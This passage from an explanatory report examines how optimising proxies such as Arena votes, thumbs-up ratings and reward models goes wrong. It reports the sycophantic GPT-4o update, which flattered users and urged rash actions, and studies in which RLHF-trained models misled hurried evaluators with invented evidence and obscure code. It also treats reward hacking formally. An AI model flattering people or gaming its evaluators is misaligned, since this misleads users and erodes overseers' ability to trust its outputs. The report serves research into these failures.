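Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the votes and prompts. They estimate that OpenAI's models took part in 20.4% of all battles and Google's in 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Arena showed models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of battles a day, ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

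LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The researchers give a separate figure of 8.9% for fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who made them, to give users a better experience.

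The imbalance matters because developers can train on what they collect. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 questions with a language model as judge, so the result can't show what would happen in a public vote. The experiment does show that training on Arena's prompts helps a model with similar prompts, but it is unknown how much this would help the model win votes.

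Arena also retires models, which then stop collecting votes. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had disappeared from battles without notice, 64% of them open, while the official list of retired models had 47. A retired model's score is based on old opponents and old prompts. If users have since started asking harder questions, the score may be a poor guide to how the model would do against current ones, because the Bradley–Terry method treats each model's strength as fixed.

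### What Arena changed

LMArena denied having an unstated policy that favoured certain companies. It pointed out that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as the system had room for. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had done no private testing before it submitted versions for their study.

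Arena has since changed several rules:

- Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if people voted on the model before its release, until enough fresh votes come in.
- Since July 2025, it has given less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that unequal sampling doesn't distort the scores.
- It keeps a public list of the models it has retired.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, also closes the loophole that Llama 4 exposed. A developer who wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

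Singh and colleagues' main demand was that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, but Arena has not adopted it. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. The researchers also proposed a limit of, for example, three versions at a time, which would cut the inflation in the table from 22 points to 9, but Arena sets no fixed limit beyond its own capacity. Reweighting the battles also does not correct the imbalance in data, because a company whose models appear more often still sees more prompts.

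### A second public ranking

Arena's ranking is similar to one produced by other voters, which suggests that it doesn't reflect only the habits of its own. Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, runs a rival ranking called *SEAL Showdown*, also based on human votes. Nineteen models appear under matching names in Showdown's March 2026 table and Arena's table from November, and the Spearman correlation between their ranks is 0.84.

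The two rankings therefore agree on the broad order, and both put the released Llama 4 Maverick at or near the bottom of the nineteen models. But they disagree about individual models, with Showdown ranking Claude Sonnet 4 above OpenAI's o3, while on Arena o3 is 67 places higher. The tables are eight months apart, and the two sites may draw different users and adjust the votes differently. Agreement between the rankings can't rule out a weakness that both groups of voters share, such as a liking for confident answers.

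### Ranking paying customers

Arena has also become a large business. It raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. In September 2025 it began selling evaluations based on its users' feedback to AI developers and other companies. By December, sales had reached an annual rate of $30 million, according to LMArena's funding announcement (2026), which lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with. The rate reached $100 million in June 2026. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*.

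Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep them happy, but also a reason to protect the ranking's reputation, because its evaluations would be worth much less without it. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which lets outsiders check part of the calculation but not how many versions of a model a customer tested in private.

The paid service also adds to the pressure on the metric, because a developer can pay for detailed feedback from the same public whose votes will later rank its model. LMArena's announcement describes developers using its evaluations to improve their models "for production use cases and user preferences".

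IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* quotes from Arena's October funding announcement, in which Arena said it was taking on the role of a neutral third party that checks whether AI is safe in actual use. On the day of the announcement, Arena launched the Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents by how often they fail in certain ways during real sessions, such as taking unauthorised actions, attributing statements to the wrong source or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

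The index scores how models behave rather than which answers people prefer, so an appealing style alone should not raise a model's score. But such measures can also reward the wrong thing. Until 30 September 2026, Arena's steerability score for agents counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right the first time got no credit. A score for recovering from command-line errors had a similar flaw until 12 October. Arena found and corrected both flaws and published its reasons.

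## User approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike Arena's voters, they usually ask for something they intend to use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly on these ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A sycophantic model may praise bad work, agree with a mistaken belief or abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

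### How the ratings entered the training

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply with several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

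$$R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of a user and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.14 lower, so training discourages flattery. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its combined score is 0.02 higher, so training encourages flattery, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

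### Good test results and a warning

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

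OpenAI's expert testers also spend time talking to each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. OpenAI relied on the good numbers over the impressions of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

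The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

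### What outsiders could check

The flattery was easy to confirm because users posted examples online, including a Reddit thread that Willison picked as his favourite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

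The cause is harder to confirm. Measuring the effect of the thumbs signal would require training the same model without it and comparing the two, but OpenAI has published neither such a comparison nor the A/B results. The investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, supports parts of OpenAI's account. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

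OpenAI wrote in its post that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than it described.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. The signal added in April can't explain the March version's sycophancy, though OpenAI's first post suggests that earlier models had also learned from thumbs ratings in some form.

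### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to trying new versions early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Outsiders can check the announcements but can't see whether a tester's doubts would now stop a launch.

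The next default model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to the Times. This is consistent with the promised changes, though it doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

### Approval and interest

BLEU, FID and reward models can all fail to predict what people will like. A thumbs-up records the reaction of the person who received the reply, so no prediction is needed. Thumbs-up ratings can still mislead developers in two ways.

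The ratings are an incomplete record of approval, because only some users give them and each rating covers a single reply. Users may welcome a compliment once and find it irritating the tenth time, which could help explain why the A/B test went well but the public complained within days of the release. The people who complained may also have differed from those in the test.

Second, people can approve of something that doesn't serve them. If someone plans to spend their savings on a cafe, a question about the rent might annoy them now but save them a lot of money months later. OpenAI would have no record of that benefit.

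Counting how often people return doesn't solve this. In a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since people who are already unhappy may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a developer can't take more use as proof of more benefit.

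### How much people favour agreement

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, looked for the origin of sycophancy in the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies for 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a logistic regression to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

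A preference this small can still have a large effect after training. Suppose an agreeable reply beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable reply's reward is then 0.24 higher. The best possible model under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, that factor is about 120, so a model that agreed 10% of the time before training would agree about 93% of the time afterwards. Real training stops earlier and other signals counteract the effect, but the calculation shows how a slight bias in the ratings could become a model's most obvious habit.

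The researchers also tested whether people and Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 would rate a persuasive falsehood above a correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they picked the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic replies that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the chosen reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

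Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to other people's mistakes, so flattery can't explain their errors. They couldn't always tell which reply was true, and the researchers had not let them look anything up. People who held the mistaken belief themselves might have done worse.

Optimising Claude 2 against the reward model during training increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Sycophancy was already present before this training began, so human comparisons can't be its only source.

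Newer work also finds a modest and uneven effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. People who choose the more agreeable reply are therefore often choosing a correct answer, and a developer who penalised all agreement would make the model worse.

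The paper also describes two studies by Cheng and colleagues from the same year. In one, sycophancy was more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four datasets, though the differences were small. The other found that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. The second result is closer to the GPT-4o case because the people who rated the advice had also received it.

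### Errors in confident prose

A reply can also win approval by sounding confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves.

The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Raters thus penalised hedging even though the hedged answers were more accurate. Those answers may have been more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

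Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises the scores, since better answers may sound more confident. The researchers' own checks are also an imperfect standard, because the researchers knew what they were testing for. But training on such scores is likely to make a model more assertive whether or not it becomes more accurate.

### Checking answers against the clock

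In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to detect. They used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

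For the questions, the researchers trained with two reward models, a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the other task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

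| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators tried.

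However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious faults in the question-answering setup. The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The model could rarely work out the right answer and got no extra reward for finding it, so the main way to raise its score was to sound persuasive.

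Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it's unknown whether people would still accept more of the remaining errors.

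In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that training software often cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because people in a hurry can't check long documents either. That is a reasonable way to imitate a hurried judge, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The results show that training can teach a model to persuade when it has little chance of being right, which is a narrower claim than the title of Wen and colleagues' own paper makes.

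The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But with only ten evaluators, the rise in their error rate is barely significant (p = 0.049).

The critics also distinguish between feedback from hired raters and feedback from users. They accept that optimising for users' approval has already made deployed systems mislead people. The GPT-4o update is therefore better evidence of the danger in practice than the experiment, although only the experiment included correct answers that people's approval could be checked against.

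### Would more careful judges solve the problem?

If the problem is that people judge quickly and without enough information, developers could give them more time, better sources or expert training. Wen and colleagues' results support this. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, so given enough time, people can answer such questions. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less.

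Sharma and colleagues compared the reward model for Claude 2 with an ideal one that always scores truthful replies higher. They used each to pick the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The replies came from a model told to be sycophantic. The selected reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the real reward model and 25% with the ideal one. Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the text that the real reward model scored also reduced sycophancy, but by much less.

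These experiments show the value of correct judgements, but not that people would judge more correctly if they took longer. None of the experiments gave the same optimised answers to both hurried and unhurried raters. In the programming task, students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more errors.

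Careful judgement is also expensive, and Wen and colleagues consider untimed expert evaluation too costly for large-scale training. They trained their task-specific reward model on 8,525 judgements, which would take 426 hours at three minutes each, or 8,525 hours if three people spent 20 minutes on each. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and their ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing.

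A reader can check whether a quotation is in a passage, but for personal advice, such as whether to leave a job or a marriage, even an expert with unlimited time may not know what is best. The user knows facts that the expert doesn't, and may reasonably want comfort more than criticism. OpenAI promised in its first post to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would detect praise that people tire of but not flattery that they continue to enjoy.

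A company also has to act on the better judgement when it has one. In April 2025, OpenAI knew its testers had doubts about the update but followed the A/B test. After GPT-5 came out, some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

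## What the cases share, where they differ, and what has been proved

The seven cases differ in what developers measured, how hard they optimised it and how much damage followed.

| Case | Measure | Evidence of agreement with people | Who optimised it, and how | What broke | What caught the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Word overlap with a human translation, later predicted human ratings | Some neural metrics matched professional translators better than crowd workers did | Translation teams, by tuning, choosing among candidates and training | "Universal translations" scored highly for any source, and the top system on metrics placed lower with people | Reading the outputs, and WMT's human ranking |
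| FID | Distance between features of real and generated images | Rank correlation of −0.03 over six face generators, −0.80 without an outlier (−1 is ideal) | Competition entrants, by copying photographs, and researchers, by training on the distance | Copies scored well, and so did images with unnatural colours | Reading the entrants' code, features from other networks, and looking at the images |
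| Text-to-image scores | Predicted choice between two pictures | PickScore predicted 70.5% of users' choices, and people guessed 68.0% | Developers, by reinforcement learning and gradients | Over-saturated colours, duplicated limbs, fewer correct objects | Other scores, and looking at the pictures |
| Reward models | Predicted choice between two replies | The larger model matched a labeler 69.7% of the time, and a second labeler did so 70.8% of the time | Researchers, by best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning | People liked the outputs less while the score kept rising | New human ratings |
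| LLM judges | A language model's verdict, with or without a rubric | GPT-4 matched a person 66% of the time, and another person did so 63% of the time | Developers, by longer answers and reinforcement learning | Credit for padding and empty answers, and medical replies that were more complete but less accurate | Stronger judges working without the rubric, and reading the outputs |
| Arena | Public votes | The votes themselves, and a rank correlation of 0.84 with a rival site | Developers, by tuning to voters and testing many versions | Meta's advertised score belonged to a model that nobody could download | Users' complaints, then a test of the released model |
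| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Users in the A/B test preferred the new version | OpenAI, by reinforcement learning | Flattery, and approval of rash plans | Public complaints, after testers had raised doubts |

In each case, the metric's score was high or rising, and someone found the fault only by using evidence that the developers had not optimised for.

In the first five cases, people disliked outputs that scored well. On Arena and in ChatGPT, people continued to approve of such outputs, at least at first, but what they approved of differed from what they would have wanted on reflection. Basing the measure more directly on people's judgements therefore removed some failures, since no reader would vote for a universal translation, but it also exposed developers to weaknesses in those judgements.

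The damage also varied. Translations chosen with BLEURT and images from generators trained on several networks' features were real improvements, but smaller ones than their scores implied. The heavily optimised Reddit summaries and the GPT-4o update were worse than what they replaced.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They describe four mechanisms, which often act together.

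Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raised the score. Suppose a metric score $M$ is the sum of quality $G$ and independent noise, both with bell-shaped distributions. If all three are measured from their averages, the expected quality of an item with score $m$ is:

$$\mathbb E[G\mid M=m]=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}\;m$$

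With equal variances, this is $m/2$. Suppose quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives scores a standard deviation of 14.1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs will then score about 25 points above average, but its expected quality will be only 12.5 points above average. Choosing with a perfect metric would raise expected quality by 17.7 points. The developer therefore gets about 70% of the available improvement, and the increase in score is twice the real gain.

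*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, illustrates this mechanism with the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It describes the mechanism as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. In the example above, the correction halves every lead. This fixes the estimates but leaves the order unchanged, so the developer still picks the same output. The choice changes only if some scores are noisier than others, as on Arena, where new models have few votes.

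Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, so it is present in all seven cases. If a developer tests 27 identical versions on Arena and publishes the best score, this effect accounts for all of the score's inflation.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those the metric was tested on. Suppose the quality of a reply with $L$ words is $L/10-L^2/4000$, and the training data contains replies of 20 to 60 words. In that range the second term is at most 0.9 points, so a reward model could reasonably learn a straight line, $0.3+0.08L$. But quality peaks at 10 when the reply has 200 words and falls to zero at 400 words, where the line predicts about 32.

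Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the learned formula was too simple. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which even a correct formula stops applying, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The universal translations, the over-saturated pictures, the strange Reddit summaries and the noise images that scored well on FID are all cases of extremal Goodhart. The GPT-4o update may be another, if people enjoy occasional compliments but not constant ones.

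In causal Goodhart, someone raises the metric by changing a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for deliberate interventions and would class merely selecting long answers as regressional or extremal Goodhart. Asking a model for as much detail as possible, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval, is clearly an intervention.

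Style had a similar role on Arena, where the experimental Llama 4 wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers. Good advice often pleases ChatGPT users, but a reply without good advice can also please them.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. The dog-drawing competition rewarded low FID, and some entrants disguised copied photographs to collect the reward. The null models that fooled LLM judges and the simulated vote-rigging on Arena are also adversarial.

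A model under training could in principle become the adversary. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that were.

Averaging ratings from more people per item reduces noise, which weakens the regressional effect, but it does not stop a metric from rewarding padding or copies.

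### Rewards that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could optimise a proxy with no risk at all. They studied policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are words. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if they put any two policies in opposite orders:

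$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that leaves room for small changes to the action probabilities in every direction. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

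A proxy can rank every pair of replies correctly and still rank two models in the wrong order. In an invented example, a model can give one of three replies, A, B or C, with true quality 2, 1 and 0, and a proxy scores them 2, 1.5 and 0. A model that always gives B averages 1 on quality and 1.5 on the proxy. A model that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse model higher.

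Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or to policies with little randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes. But if a developer only compares a fixed, finite list of finished models, some imperfect but informative proxy always exists that never reverses their order. For the three models that always give A, always give B or always give C, one such proxy gives scores of 2, 2 and 0.

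*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies a missing condition in the theorem about finite sets. The theorem fails if all the policies lie on a single line when each is plotted as a point by how often it takes each action in each situation. The paper treats this as a minor oversight and rederives the main theorem as a special case of a more general result.

The theorems are sound, but they set a very demanding standard for calling a proxy unhackable. In the example with A, B and C, a developer who optimised the proxy completely would get a model that always gives A, the best reply. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* credits Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking as optimisation that lowers true performance, but their formal condition requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They write that hackability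 is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as the low score a dishwashing robot would get for solving climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the standard clearly too restrictive. It considers proxies that correlate with true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training, and defines hacking as occurring when the best policy for the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition, which is closer to what developers worry about. Under it, the proxy for A, B and C is safe, because the best policy for that proxy always gives A and no reference policy can do better.

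### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when a proxy, like a rubric or a thumbs-up, leaves out some of the things people value. In their model, a robot optimises such a proxy, and the things people value compete for limited resources.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. People value the sum, and resources limit the sum of the squares to 100. The designers put only the first two attributes into the proxy. With invented starting values, optimisation could proceed like this:

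| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, too few resources go to revenue and engagement, so shifting more to them helps. After the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs each further gain in the proxy. This happens even though no one has miscalculated and the proxy contains no noise.

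In the table, the loss stops growing when the omitted attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if going far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds for every fixed proxy that increases with its own attributes and omits at least one other, provided the robot pushes the proxy towards its maximum. Diminishing returns, where each extra unit of an attribute is worth less relative to its cost, are typical of situations that meet the condition.

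The medical model trained on rubrics resembles the last row of the table because its answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. But developers often start with a model that could improve in every respect. For example, the image generator trained on HPS scored higher than the original on consistency, realism and beauty. The theorem concerns the end of the process and gives no estimate of how long such shared gains last.

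In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) make the stronger claim that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They borrow a model from economics in which an agent divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. The agent puts too little effort into the unevaluated dimensions, and total quality falls short of the best possible.

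The shortfall can be small, however. Suppose two equally important dimensions each have a quality equal to the square root of the effort put in, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The best split is 50–50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation leads the agent to give the unmeasured dimension half the weight of the measured one, the split becomes 80–20 and the total falls to 13.4, a loss of 5%. The proof compares the agent with a perfectly evaluated one, so it can't show that an imperfect evaluation is worse than none.

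Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation will cover a shrinking share of quality as agents get more tools, because the number of pairs of tools grows with the square of the number of tools. This assumes that a meaningful share of pairs adds a separate dimension of quality and that each dimension takes some effort to evaluate. A check on the final result, such as whether a booking exists, can cover many interactions at once.

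### Rare and very large errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty protects real quality, treating the reward as quality plus error. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. They become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

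With a heavy-tailed error, a model can raise its average reward by occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that errors above $t$ average $2t$. To raise the average reward by about 10, the model must produce such outputs with probability $5/t$. For $t=1{,}000$, this is one output in 200, and the KL divergence is about 0.04. For $t=100{,}000$, it is one in 20,000, and the divergence is only 0.0006. If the error followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.0006 would allow the average reward to rise by at most 0.035 standard deviations.

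Kwa and colleagues proved that this works whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model. Some models then have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as you like. Almost all of such a model's outputs are unchanged, so its quality is about the same as before training. They call this result "catastrophic" in the sense that optimisation achieves nothing, although the model gets no worse.

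The opposite result needs more assumptions. If quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes real quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

To find out which situation is realistic, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it was useless for offsetting the penalty.

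This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, both small by current standards. If the reward models that Gao and colleagues studied also had light-tailed errors, those errors must have depended on quality, because with independent errors quality would have kept rising, and it fell. Such dependence would arise if optimisation reached bad replies that the reward model overrated. Kwa and colleagues also stress that their proof shows only that the harmless-looking but useless models exist. Training might well find better ones.

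### When optimisation helps, stalls or harms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that error is independent of quality. They considered only outputs that score above a threshold and raised the threshold towards the maximum.

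| Outcome | Correlation between score and quality among the selected outputs | Average quality of the selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

They proved that the outcome is benign if quality and error follow a joint bell curve and quality varies more than error. With $a$ for the variance of quality, $b$ for the variance of the error and $c$ for their covariance, average quality above a high threshold $m$ is approximately:

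$$\mathbb E[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m$$

If quality and error are independent and have equal variances, the fraction is again one half. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71 over all outputs, but 0.32 among those scoring more than two standard deviations above average. A test on only these top outputs would therefore show less than half the overall correlation with human judgement, even though selecting by the metric still favours better outputs. A drop in agreement among the best systems is not enough to show harm.

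The fraction in the formula is negative only when $a+c$ is negative, which means score and quality were negatively correlated from the start. Under these bell-curve assumptions, a metric that agrees with people on a pool of outputs can't do harm when someone uses it to select from the same pool. But Gao and colleagues found that quality eventually fell even under best-of-$n$, so real reward models don't satisfy these assumptions.

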